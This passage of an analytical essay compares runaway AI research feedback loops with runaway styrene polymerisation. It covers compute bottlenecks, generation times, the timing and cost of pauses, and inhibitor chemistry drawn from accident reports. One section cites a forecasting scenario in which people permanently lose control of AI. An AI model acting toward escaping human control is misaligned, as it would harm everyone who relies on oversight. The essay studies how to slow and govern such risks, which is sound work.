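Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI research is to this threshold using an index of AI capability maintained by Epoch AI. By their rough calculation, the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and mid-2026. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out at about 9% per point if the benefit was close to zero at the start of that period.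 On these figures, the loop has about three fifths of the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overstated the benefit, which would make the loop weaker still. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising, and a sixteen-month average is a poor guide to the latest models.

This supports Burtsev's view that the threshold depends on the strength of the feedback, not on reaching full automation. It also shows that AI can speed up research a good deal without a runaway. A loop at three fifths of the threshold still adds to progress, but it can't keep accelerating without more people or chips.

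The loop could also cross the threshold and then drop back below it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until it has little left to improve there. If AI can improve a part that accounts for half the cost of training a model, eliminating that part's cost entirely would only halve the total. Such spurts seem most likely where a computer can easily check the results, as with making code run faster. The results of designing a new kind of model are harder to check.

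### The compute bottleneck

The main objection to a runaway in AI research is that experiments need chips. Researchers often can't tell in advance whether an idea will work, so they have to train models to find out. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. They could run their experiments more cleverly, but only up to a point, after which the growing difficulty of finding ideas would slow them down.

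Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out a precise version of this objection before arguing against it. The version uses a standard economic formula for combining two inputs, here research labour L and computing power K:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, and all three quantities equal 1 today. The parameter ρ says how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. At ρ = 0, every tenfold increase in labour multiplies the pace by 3.2, however much labour there already is. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With K still at 1, the formula then approaches

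Y = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

For ρ = −0.2 this is 2⁵, or 32, so even an unlimited number of perfect researchers could make progress only about 30 times as fast as today.

| Research labour | Pace if ρ = 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 32 | 5.7 |

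Near the ceiling, additional AI researchers add almost nothing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows. Any negative ρ therefore ends the runaway eventually if computing power stays fixed. The important question is how much progress happens first. Epoch AI pointed to a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4, and argued that a bottleneck of that strength would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Estimates from across the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, with ceilings from about 2 to about 100. Forethought's simulations assume ρ = 0, so they have no such ceiling.

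There is little direct evidence from AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated in 2025 how easily leading AI companies can replace computing power with labour, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. Computing power and labour readily replace each other in one version, but hardly at all in the other, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments that matter. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

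Forethought gives several reasons to expect a ρ closer to zero in AI research than in manufacturing. The economic studies covered cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measured the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Over longer periods, companies weaken bottlenecks by reorganising production around what is plentiful, and AI researchers might do this within weeks. Forethought also finds the low ceilings implausible, since abundant labour could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small ones. In its rough ranking, the most important reason is that AI can improve by several routes, and a shortage of chips would have to block all of them. Some routes, such as better software around an existing model, may need few large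 experiments.

Forethought also replies that the bottleneck is the number of experiments, not the number of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given kind. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative, and their number would stay fixed. But Forethought points out that software progress didn't slow down over the past decade, even though the world's capacity for such experiments fell because the largest models grew faster than the supply of chips.

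Hans Gundlach and colleagues exposed a weakness in that reply in 2025, when they retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for an efficiency gain of about 6,900 times between 2012 and 2023. Of this, a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training, and a factor of only 2.6 came from changes that would help at any scale. If Tadepalli had used that last figure alone, r would have been about 0.1, far below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found mostly improvements that depend on scale because they expected to have more chips each year, in which case they could look for other kinds if the supply stopped growing. This can't be tested against the historical record, because the supply of chips never stopped growing.

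The penalty for parallel work is also hard to extrapolate. The usual models keep λ constant, so doubling the workforce always raises the pace by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls that implausible for the very large workforces that automation would create, although its author still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion.

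Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year, despite the bottleneck. In the table, a ρ of −0.2 makes little difference when labour is ten times today's level but a large difference when it is 100,000 times. The bottleneck would therefore do more to limit how far a runaway goes than to prevent one from starting.

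Computing power would also keep growing, and AI could help with that. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that the software loop could sustain an acceleration by itself at about 50%. The figure is 65% for better chip designs and 80% for building more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop in which higher output funds more research. In its simulation, fully automated software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. The loops with the best odds are also the slowest, because they involve factories and investment. They make an eventual acceleration more likely, but one that depended on them would take longer to begin.

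### The time it takes to go round the loop

If p is above 1 in the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A reaches infinity at a finite time, which appears as a vertical asymptote on a graph. Hardly anyone expects this to happen literally. In a result published in August 2026, Ord showed that even in theory an asymptote is harder to reach than the equation suggests, because the equation assumes that every improvement feeds back immediately.

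In reality, a company trains a model, uses it for research and applies the results to train the next one. The time each cycle takes is called the generation time. Suppose it is fixed at half a year and each cycle raises A by A². Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after two and a half years, more than three million. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity after six months, when the stepped version has only doubled. The stepped version grows much faster than any exponential, but it is finite at every date because only finitely many cycles fit into any period.

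An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many trips in a finite time. Let Tₙ be the duration of the nth trip. Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
2. A grows beyond every limit as the number of trips increases.

Trips of 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on add up to 4 years, so they meet the first condition. Trips of 1 year, half a year, a third of a year and so on do not, even though they also shrink towards zero. The first thousand take about seven and a half years, the first million about fourteen, and the total has no limit. Larger gains per trip can't make up for trips that shrink too slowly. If the trips shrink fast enough, adding 1 to A each time is sufficient.

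Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving a model's main training takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that changes only a small part of what makes it good at research. Forethought had argued that training could get steadily shorter because developers could use part of each efficiency gain for speed. A 30-fold gain, for example, could make training three times as fast and leave a factor of ten for a more capable model. Ord expects these time savings to reach a limit. If they do, growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote becomes the usual case rather than a mathematical curiosity.

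Ord considers the following course plausible:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work, and the generation time falls. The growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher machine speed.
4. AI approaches some limit, and growth levels off.

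The acceleration in this account is a transition between two steady rates and ends by itself, but that doesn't make it safe. Ord points out that research running ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year, even with no change in the shape of the curve.

A styrene tank follows the continuous equation more closely. Heat from one reaction speeds up the next almost immediately, so the generation time is negligible compared with the days the runaway takes. The equation for an uncooled tank has a vertical asymptote, and a real tank departs from the equation only when the styrene runs out or the tank bursts.

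### How sharp the threshold is

Semenov's threshold can be so sharp that a tiny difference in pressure separates a slow reaction from an explosion. Forethought's central assumptions imply a much more gradual threshold for AI. Forethought sets λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25, but counts labour as only half of the research input, which reduces the effective λ to 0.3. That makes r 1.2 and p 1.05. Each time efficiency doubles, the larger workforce speeds research up by 23% and the harder problems slow it by 16%, for a net gain of 3.5%.

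When the gain is this small, the two sides of the threshold take a long time to diverge. In Forethought's median case, software efficiency doubles about every eleven days just after full automation. If r then stayed at 1.1, a millionfold improvement would take a little over six months. At 0.9, below the threshold, it would take a little over nine months. Society would have trouble coping with either pace. Semenov found that the threshold is similarly blurred in reactions whose rate depends only weakly on temperature.

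The same numbers are evidence against a quiet period, since the AI loop's early stage is slow only compared with what might follow. The tank's heating rate and the AI model's percentage growth rate both double once half the time to the asymptote has passed. By then, uncooled styrene at 45 °C has warmed by about 7 °C out of a possible 280. AI software has improved a millionfold with p = 1.05, and fivefold even with the highest values of λ and r that Forethought considers.

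Premise 1 therefore holds in a weak form. The models have a threshold, AI research may be close to it, and crossing it might matter less than automation itself. In Forethought's median case, full automation makes software progress eight times as fast as it was in the early 2020s. After that, efficiency would have to double another twenty times before feedback doubled the pace once, and Forethought expects r to fall below 1 before then as software approaches its limits. Premise 2 holds only if "slow" means today's pace, at which the efficiency of AI software roughly triples every year. That slow stage would end as companies hand their research over to AI, even if r turned out to be below 1.

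## How the cost of slowing a feedback loop changes with time

According to Premise 3, damping takes less effort in the slow stage than later. For a chemical tank, this follows from the formula for the time left. For AI research, it depends on how the loop grows and how people slow it. For example, stopping all work for six weeks can produce the same delay at any date. The AI calculations here illustrate an equation and are not forecasts.

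### Cooling a tank early and late

An uncooled tank has (RT²/E) ÷ g days left, where g is the rate at which the reaction warms it, in degrees per day. To hold the temperature steady, a cooling system has to take off the same g degrees a day. Rearranging the formula gives

cooling needed = (RT²/E) ÷ time left

For styrene, RT²/E is about 10 °C and changes only slowly as the tank warms, so the cooling needed roughly doubles whenever the time left halves. With ten days left, 100 tonnes of styrene needs about 2 kilowatts of cooling, roughly the power of an electric kettle. With one day left it needs 21 kilowatts, and with one hour left it needs 500.

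A chiller of fixed capacity can therefore stop the warming only if it starts early enough. One that can remove 50 kilowatts of heat can hold this tank steady if it starts more than about ten hours before the runaway would occur. If it starts later, it can only slow the warming.

The crew could also chill the tank once, by 10 °C, and then leave it alone. At any stage, this means removing about 500 kilowatt-hours of heat, and it multiplies the time left by about 2.7. The crew gains 17 days if it does this with ten days left, but less than two hours if it waits until one hour is left.

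### Three ways to slow an accelerating loop

The AI equation dA/dt = kA^p gives a similar result if p is above 1. Let g now be the monthly growth rate of A as a proportion of A, so g = kA^(p−1). The time A takes to reach infinity is the sum of dA/(kA^p) over every level from the present one upwards, which comes to

time left = A^(1−p) ÷ ((p−1)k) = 1 ÷ ((p−1)g)

Now suppose that some measure takes away a proportion m of A each month:

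dA/dt = kA^p − mA

A stays steady when m equals g, so the damping needed is

m = 1 ÷ ((p−1) × time left)

As in the tank, halving the time left doubles the damping needed. The table compares damping with two other measures, halving A once and stopping all research for six weeks. It uses p = 1.5, which makes the arithmetic easy but is much higher than the 1.05 that Forethought's central assumptions imply.

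| Time left | Monthly damping that holds A steady | Delay from halving A | Delay from a six-week stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 8.3% | 10 months | 6 weeks |
| 6 months | 33% | 2.5 months | 6 weeks |
| 1 month | 200% | 12 days | 6 weeks |

Holding A steady is the hardest of these to turn into a policy, because software does not lose efficiency by itself. The closest practical option might be to withdraw research chips as fast as the software improves, so that the AI workforce stops growing. A regulator would have to withdraw about 8% of the remaining chips each month if 24 months were left, and half of those remaining every ten or eleven days if one month were left.

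Halving A multiplies the time left by 2^(p−1), which is 1.41 when p is 1.5. In practice, this would mean moving research back to less efficient software. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a similar measure, making companies do their AI research with models that are nine months old. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares this option with other ways of pacing AI. A rule that permanently halved the speed of research would gain more time. It would double the time left, adding 24 months in the first row of the table and one month in the last.

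A six-week stop is different because the equation contains no calendar. Research resumes at the level of A where it stopped, and everything afterwards happens six weeks later than it would have. A temporary slowdown follows the same rule, so running at half speed for six weeks delays the rapid phase by three weeks whether it comes early or late. (Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to put off its next large training run by at least six weeks was only a partial stop, since smaller-scale research continued.)

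Holding A steady or halving it therefore costs less if done early, but stopping early has no such advantage unless the cost of stopping rises over time. That cost probably does rise for a company that stops alone. With p = 1.5 and 24 months left, a rival that keeps working through those six weeks makes its software 14% more efficient. With three months left, the rival's software becomes four times as efficient in the same six weeks. If every company stops, none loses ground to the others, so this reason for stopping early doesn't apply.

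An early stop can even delay the rapid phase less than a late one, because new chips keep arriving while research is paused. Suppose the chip supply doubles every six months and research speed grows with its square root, as Gan assumes. If the rapid phase is 24 months away, the chips available by then would do research four times as fast as today's, even without better software. A company that stops for six weeks now and then uses all its new chips would delay the rapid phase by only about 12 days. With one month left, the same stop would delay it by about six weeks.

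To preserve the full delay from an early stop, the company would have to keep some of its new chips out of capability research afterwards. Gan calculates that a laboratory that starts a year late could repeat its original path with one eighth of its chips instead of one half. The rest could go to safety research or customers, but only if a rule or agreement kept them there.

### Growth that is only exponential

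If p is exactly 1, A grows by the same percentage every month and the damping needed never rises. A loop that grows at 8.3% a month needs 8.3% damping both today and in two years. Because there is no asymptote, "time left" means the time until A reaches some chosen level. Halving A postpones that date by about eight months, however close it is. The early advantage in the table therefore depends on faster-than-exponential growth.

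According to Semenov, many heat-releasing reactions follow an exponential law for the first 20 to 30% of the transformation. In an autocatalytic reaction whose product multiplies 2.7-fold each day, removing half the product delays the reaction by about 17 hours, whether the tank contains a gram of it or a tonne. But half a gram is much easier to remove than half a tonne. Acting early can therefore take less effort, even with exponential growth, if the effort depends on the absolute amount to be dealt with. For AI, that amount might be the number of data centres to inspect or the number of companies able to train a leading model.

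Growth only slightly faster than exponential gives little advantage either. With p = 1.05 and 24 months left, A would already be growing at 83% a month, and halving A would gain less than four weeks. A loop that accelerates this weakly is either many years from its asymptote or already growing very fast.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, the damping needed would rise by ten percentage points a month, but A would not reach infinity at any finite date. The damping needed could instead level off once the generation time reached its floor. The equation gives the 200% in the table if no such limit applies first.

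### Preventing a runaway or postponing it

The same measure can prevent a runaway if it starts early but barely delay one if it starts late. Suppose a permanent rule removes 10% of A each month and p is 1.5. Without the rule, A grows at 10% a month when the rapid phase is 20 months away. If the rule begins before that point, A shrinks, and the rapid phase does not come while the rule lasts. If the rule begins when the rapid phase is 12 months away, the delay is about six months. The delay falls to about five weeks if the rule begins with six months left, and to less than a day with one month left.

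The rule creates something like a temperature of no return, because the damping outweighs the growth only when A is below a certain level. Somebody would have to keep the damping going, since A would start to accelerate again when it ended.

Neither a six-week stop nor a single halving of A prevents the runaway, because both leave p unchanged. Even a permanent cut in research speed only delays it. Preventing it for good would require lowering p to 1 or below. One possible way is to require people to do some essential part of the research, since the tasks closed to AI would eventually hold back the rest. That would work only while the rule held and nobody found a way around the human step.

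Merely postponing a runaway reaction is easier to accept with a chemical cargo than in AI research, because a ship's crew that gains two weeks may reach port and unload the cargo. The value of extra time in AI research depends on what people do with it.

### What an extra month is worth

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates this for a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. In it, AI takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, and there is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it. Progress is slow for the first year, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

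In this model, a pause gives safety researchers time to find methods that make every later system safer, but it also keeps the current system, which has its own monthly risk, in use for longer. Gan measures both effects in cumulative hazard, the monthly risk added up over time; a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total of 1.386. With the usual share of chips devoted to safety research, a one-month pause at the start lowers the total by 0.117. The reduction shrinks as the pause starts later, and from month 15.9 a pause raises the total. By then the current system is dangerous, and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer.

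This means researchers make better use of an early stop than of a later one of the same length, an advantage that the equation for A leaves out. The advantage depends on early safety research remaining useful for later, stronger systems, and nobody has measured how useful it remains. Gan presents the numbers as consequences of the forecasting group's judgements, not as estimates.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues for pausing late. Before highly capable systems exist, safety researchers must work on weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. He expects very fast safety progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for about a year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years once the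 system exists, and sometimes to speed up before then.

Gan tests a version of this argument with a 12-month pause that moves research chips to safety work. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the scenario, the best time to start the pause is still the beginning. If half of the early knowledge also loses its value, the best start moves to month 9.2. Starting then leaves a 27% risk of catastrophe, compared with 30% for starting at once and 75% for not pausing. In this case, pausing matters much more than choosing between the two dates.

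Delay also harms people outside the laboratory. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and he assumes that superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths. On that assumption, a six-week delay loses about seven million lives, whether it comes early or late. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives future generations more weight. He weighs the benefits of delay against the current annual death rate of 0.75% and a 0.1% annual risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. He concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, which he thinks would be easy for at least the first few years.

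A pause may hold for only a limited time, which is another risk of starting early. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a group that ignored the pause and had a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, but he doubts that one could last for decades. A coalition that can hold back AI for only three years might waste them by starting before it knows what it needs to fix. But he notes that increasingly capable AI could make biological attacks more likely, so waiting at a later stage might be more dangerous than waiting now.

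### The price of a false alarm

The main objection to acting early is that people know least about the danger then. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can change its course fairly easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, society depends on it and changing course is difficult. The same process reveals the harm and makes the technology hard to control because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, a technology's effects become clear only as people deploy it, expand its use and build it into social and economic life.

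Collingridge's explanation for rising costs, unlike the one in the equations, does not require a runaway, since competition and long lead times can also make a technology harder to change. AI could become harder to restrain even if p were exactly 1, for example once hospitals and public services could no longer work without it. His argument supports premise 3 on economic and political grounds, but it also makes premise 4 harder to satisfy.

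Acting early on a warning sign has the lower expected cost only if the chance of a real runaway is greater than the cost of early action divided by the cost of late action. Suppose that early action costs 10 units, late action costs 40, and a warning sign has an 80% chance of being a false alarm. Acting early costs 10 whether or not the alarm is real. Waiting until the danger is certain costs 40 in one case out of five, or 8 on average, so waiting is the better choice even though late action costs four times as much. With these costs, early action is better only if the chance of a real runaway is above 25%.

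How likely a measure must be to be needed before early action is justified depends on how its cost changes with time. The damping needed to hold A steady rises 24-fold between 24 months and one month. If the cost rises by the same factor, acting early has the lower expected cost whenever the probability that the measure will be needed is above about 4%. If a stop costs the same at every date, cost alone never justifies acting before the evidence is in.

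The calculation changes if late action can fail. Suppose that it fails half the time and that failure costs a further 200 units. Waiting then costs 28 on average, and early action wins easily. But people also have a third choice, which is to prepare. Suppose that preparation costs 1 unit, halves the price of late action to 20 and cuts its failure rate to one in ten:

| Choice | Cost if the alarm is false (80%) | Average cost if it is real (20%) | Average overall |
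|---|---|---|---|
| Act early | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait unprepared | 0 | 140 | 28 |
| Prepare, then wait | 1 | 41 | 9 |

In this example, preparing is slightly better than the other options. If the chance of a real runaway were above 22.5%, acting early would be best. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that early action always works and that people recognise a real runaway while late action is still possible.

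False alarms may also do harm that this table omits. Carlsmith warns that badly judged restraint could cause a backlash and make the next attempt at restraint harder, without making anyone safer. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) quote Samuel Butler, who asked in 1872 whether the progress of machines should not be "checked while we can still check it". They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal.

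### Keeping the option to slow down

The usual reply is that early decisions need not be final. Collingridge recommended choices that people can reverse or correct later, because he doubted that they could predict a technology's effects well enough to get everything right in advance. People can end a pause that proves unnecessary, losing mainly time and money, but they may be unable to take back a dangerous capability once its methods have spread.

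Koh and Sanguanmoo build this asymmetry into a mathematical model. A company can learn about a technology by scaling it up or by waiting, but it cannot scale it back down. Holding back today therefore has an option value, because if bad news arrives later, the technology will still be at a level where stopping helps. But holding back also delays the benefits and whatever can be learned only through use. The best policy in their model is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period, which changes as evidence arrives. This policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company has learned or how much risk it wants to take.

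Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which researchers repeatedly test a finished system before releasing it. The tests usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 20% one. Even so, releasing the system sooner after good results and later after bad ones does better than any fixed delay. He adds that this works only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

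Carlsmith calls the preparation for such a policy "building the brakes". It would include ways to monitor chips and agreements that countries could activate if the evidence worsened. Much of this sacrifices far less than a pause would, so the objection about false alarms applies less to it. But these measures also take time to work. In the example with p = 1.5, a measure that needs six months to take effect comes too late unless the decision comes before A is growing at 33% a month.

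## How inhibitors work, run out and fail

About 1.5 kilograms of the inhibitor TBC can protect 100 tonnes of styrene, so damping can take very little material. But premise 5 requires damping to last and to reach the whole process, and accident reports and laboratory experiments show in detail how an inhibitor can fail to do either.

### How a few molecules protect a tank

Heat and light produce radicals in styrene, which are highly reactive because each has an unpaired electron. A radical attaches itself to a styrene molecule, and the result is also a radical, so it attaches to another molecule and the chain grows. One radical can link thousands of molecules before it reacts with another radical and both chains stop growing. An inhibitor that removes the radical at the start prevents all those links, so very little is needed. At 15 parts per million (ppm) by weight, a tank contains roughly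 one molecule of TBC for every 100,000 of styrene.

TBC needs oxygen dissolved in the styrene to work. The High-Power Committee's *The Styrene Vapour Release Accident at M/s LG Polymers India Pvt. Ltd* (2020), the report of an official Indian inquiry, explains why. A new radical can react with styrene and start a polymer chain, or react with oxygen and become a peroxide radical. The reaction with oxygen is much faster, so most radicals become peroxide radicals if there is enough oxygen. TBC then neutralises the peroxide radicals and turns into a quinone. Without TBC, they would react with styrene and form chains of their own.

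Each radical removed in this way uses up some TBC. If radicals form at a steady rate r and each TBC molecule disposes of n of them, a stock of C molecules lasts for

delay = nC ÷ r

This delay is the induction time of inhibited styrene. Melhem explains in *Polymerization Reactions Inhibitor Modeling* that an inhibitor has to run out completely before the reaction can reach its normal speed, whereas a retarder, while it lasts, only slows the reaction. TBC doesn't fit neatly into either group. In *Pilot-Scale Evaluation of the Inhibition of Exothermic Runaway*, Snee and Cusco (2004) injected it into styrene that was already running away and described its effect as, strictly speaking, retardation.

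### Eight weeks at 40 °C

Rowe and colleagues, who work for the testing company DEKRA, kept styrene under air for eight weeks at 40 °C, which they considered a reasonable average temperature for a container on a ship near the equator. They regularly measured the remaining TBC and heated samples in a calorimeter that lets almost no heat escape. They used the results to estimate how long an uncooled tank would take to run away.

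| Week | TBC left | Time left from 40 °C | Time left from 25 °C | Temperature at which 24 hours are left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.6 ppm | 3.87 days | 13.6 days | 58 °C |
| 2 | 6.5 ppm | 2.21 days | 7.0 days | 51 °C |
| 4 | 3.2 ppm | 1.73 days | 5.2 days | 48 °C |
| 6 | 1.6 ppm | 1.45 days | 4.2 days | 46 °C |
| 8 | 0 ppm | 1.06 days | 2.9 days | 41 °C |

The estimates assume that no heat escapes and that a simple Arrhenius law holds at temperatures where the reaction was too slow for the calorimeter to detect. The stored styrene spent eight weeks at 40 °C without running away because it could lose heat to its surroundings.

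The TBC disappeared more slowly as less of it remained. Its concentration in the styrene fell by 3.7 ppm in the first week but by only about 0.5 ppm in the seventh, a loss of very roughly 30% of the remaining TBC each week. Dividing the initial amount by the first week's loss gives 3.4 weeks, less than half the time the TBC lasted. But Rowe and colleagues cite earlier findings that TBC becomes ineffective below about 4 ppm, and the concentration passed that level during the fourth week, close to the 3.4-week estimate.

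Styrene loses TBC much faster at higher temperatures. Rowe and colleagues quote industry figures of 1 ppm lost every 11 days at 25 °C, every 7 days at 30 °C and every 1.5 days at 40 °C. (In the DEKRA experiment, the first week's loss was 1 ppm every 1.9 days.) A tank that starts with 15 ppm and needs fresh inhibitor at 10 ppm would therefore need it after 55 days at 25 °C, but after about a week at 40 °C.

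The High-Power Committee used a formula by Harold Fisher for the same purpose:

days of protection = A e^(E/RT) C^1.3

Here C is the amount of TBC in ppm, and A and E are constants fitted to data. With 15 ppm, the formula gives 549 days at 20 °C, 133 at 30 °C and 35 at 40 °C. A rise of 10 °C, which speeds up polymerisation about 2.7-fold, cuts the protection to roughly a quarter. For the DEKRA sample, the formula gives 28 days, close to the time the sample took to fall below 4 ppm. But another set of figures in the committee's report gives styrene with 12 to 15 ppm of TBC only one or two months at 29 °C, less than half what the formula predicts. Because published estimates differ this much, a plant can't safely replace measurements with a calculation.

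### Ordinary doses and emergency doses

Once styrene is running away, the usual 10 to 15 ppm of TBC is far too little. Rowe and colleagues recommend a short stop of more than 1,000 ppm, about 70 to 100 times as much, usually of a different substance, such as diethylhydroxylamine. The dose is so much larger because hot styrene forms radicals much faster. If Fisher's formula still held at 65 °C, a given amount of TBC would last only about 1/150 as long as at 25 °C.

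Even this dose works only temporarily. The Styrene Producers Association's *Styrene Monomer* (2024) defines a short stop as a substance that halts polymerisation until the reaction has consumed it. The plant then has to reprocess the styrene or throw it away. Early inhibition therefore costs less, because it uses less of the chemical and the styrene remains fit for sale.

### When nobody measures the stock

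Labels can be a poor guide to how much inhibitor is left, though people often rely on them and on schedules. Rowe and colleagues bought styrene from four laboratory suppliers. One sample labelled as containing 10 to 20 ppm of TBC contained about 220 ppm, and another labelled 10 to 15 ppm contained about 5 ppm. A buyer who trusted the second label would have started with at most half the expected protection.

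In 2005 a railway tank car with about 80 tonnes of styrene stood in Cincinnati for nine months, long enough for the inhibitor to run out. The High-Power Committee reports that the styrene then polymerised and built up pressure until a safety valve opened, which released styrene but prevented an explosion. Leaving the car standing too long was enough to cause this, even without a mistake in the chemistry.

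Testing solves the problem only if it is frequent enough. The industry's schedule is one inhibitor test a week up to 20 °C, two or three a week between 20 and 25 °C, and one a day above that. At 40 °C, the inhibitor level could fall from 15 ppm to 10 ppm between weekly tests, which would use up the whole safety margin.

### Heat and missing oxygen

A warm spell late in storage can still shorten the protection. By the industry figures, a tank that starts with 15 ppm of TBC and spends 22 days at 25 °C loses 2 ppm, leaving 33 days at that temperature before it reaches 10 ppm. If the tank then warms to 40 °C, those 33 days shrink to four and a half. The heat can come from sources other than the reaction. On the *Stolt Groenland*, heated cargoes in neighbouring tanks warmed the styrene.

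This creates a second feedback loop. As a tank warms, it uses its inhibitor faster, and once the inhibitor is weak, polymerisation warms the tank further. Heat also reduces the amount of oxygen that can dissolve in styrene, and the extra vapour pushes air out of the space above the liquid. The High-Power Committee gives these storage times for styrene with 12 to 15 ppm of TBC:

| Temperature | Saturated with oxygen | Less than 3 ppm of oxygen |
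|---|---|---|
| 15.6 °C | 5–6 months | 10–15 days |
| 29.4 °C | 1–2 months | 4–5 days |
| 43.3 °C | 8–12 days | less than 24 hours |

The amount of TBC is the same in both columns, so a test for TBC alone would not reveal the danger.

TBC needs some oxygen to work, but operators may replace the air above liquid styrene with nitrogen to prevent fire, because styrene vapour can't burn in gas with less than about 9% oxygen. Rowe and colleagues recommend keeping the oxygen level in the gas between 3% and 8%. TotalEnergies, which produces styrene, warns customers not to use nitrogen unless they can keep at least 15 ppm of oxygen dissolved in the liquid. The High-Power Committee puts the minimum at 8 ppm. A lack of oxygen is mainly a problem during long storage. An earlier study that Rowe and colleagues cite found that nitrogen did not disable TBC during an emergency injection, perhaps because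 the process was over so quickly.

### Poor mixing and late doses

An inhibitor also has to reach the radicals. Snee and Cusco, of the UK's Health and Safety Laboratory, tested this by starting a runaway in about a litre of styrene and injecting TBC when the liquid reached a chosen temperature. With the stirrer running, an injection at 120 °C stopped the rise almost at once. At 130 °C, where the liquid was warming twice as fast, the injection took longer to work, but the temperature rose only to 133 °C.

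They then repeated the 130 °C experiment but switched off the stirrer shortly before the injection. The liquid was warming at 30 °C a minute before the injection and 29 °C a minute after it. It reached 168 °C, and a relief valve had to open. On video, the colour that marked the inhibitor stayed around the end of the injection pipe. The dose was large enough to stop the reaction, but it never reached most of the liquid.

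Larger trials had better results. In a 340-litre reactor with 170 kilograms of styrene, TBC injected at 120 °C stopped the runaway at full stirring speed, at half speed, and when the stirrer had stopped just before the injection. With the stirrer stopped, the liquid was probably still moving, and the TBC entered under pressure, which would have helped spread it. The trials don't show what would happen in a storage tank several thousand times larger whose contents have been still for hours.

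Mixing is also a problem in storage tanks, because TBC tends to sink. Rowe and colleagues therefore recommend circulating a ship's styrene at least twice a week. TBC also stays behind when styrene evaporates, because it boils at a much higher temperature. Styrene that condenses on the tank roof therefore contains no inhibitor and gradually hardens into hanging lumps of polymer, even if more TBC is added to the liquid.

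Mixing becomes harder as polymerisation proceeds, because long polymer chains thicken the liquid. Rowe and colleagues say that a short stop must go in while the styrene is still mobile. In one case recorded in ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents, the first warnings from a reactor making polyester resin were a rise in temperature and in the power needed for stirring. The contents were already thickening by then, which would make any remedy harder to mix in. Staff turned on the cooling and sprayed the reactor with hoses, and more than an hour and a half later managers decided to bubble gas through the liquid.

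### The leak at Visakhapatnam

Several of these failures coincided at the LG Polymers factory in Visakhapatnam, India, where a tank released styrene vapour into the surrounding villages on 7 May 2020. Twelve people died and 585 needed hospital treatment. The factory had been closed since the night of 24 March because of the Covid-19 lockdown, with 1,937 tonnes of styrene in the tank, and was due to restart on the day of the leak.

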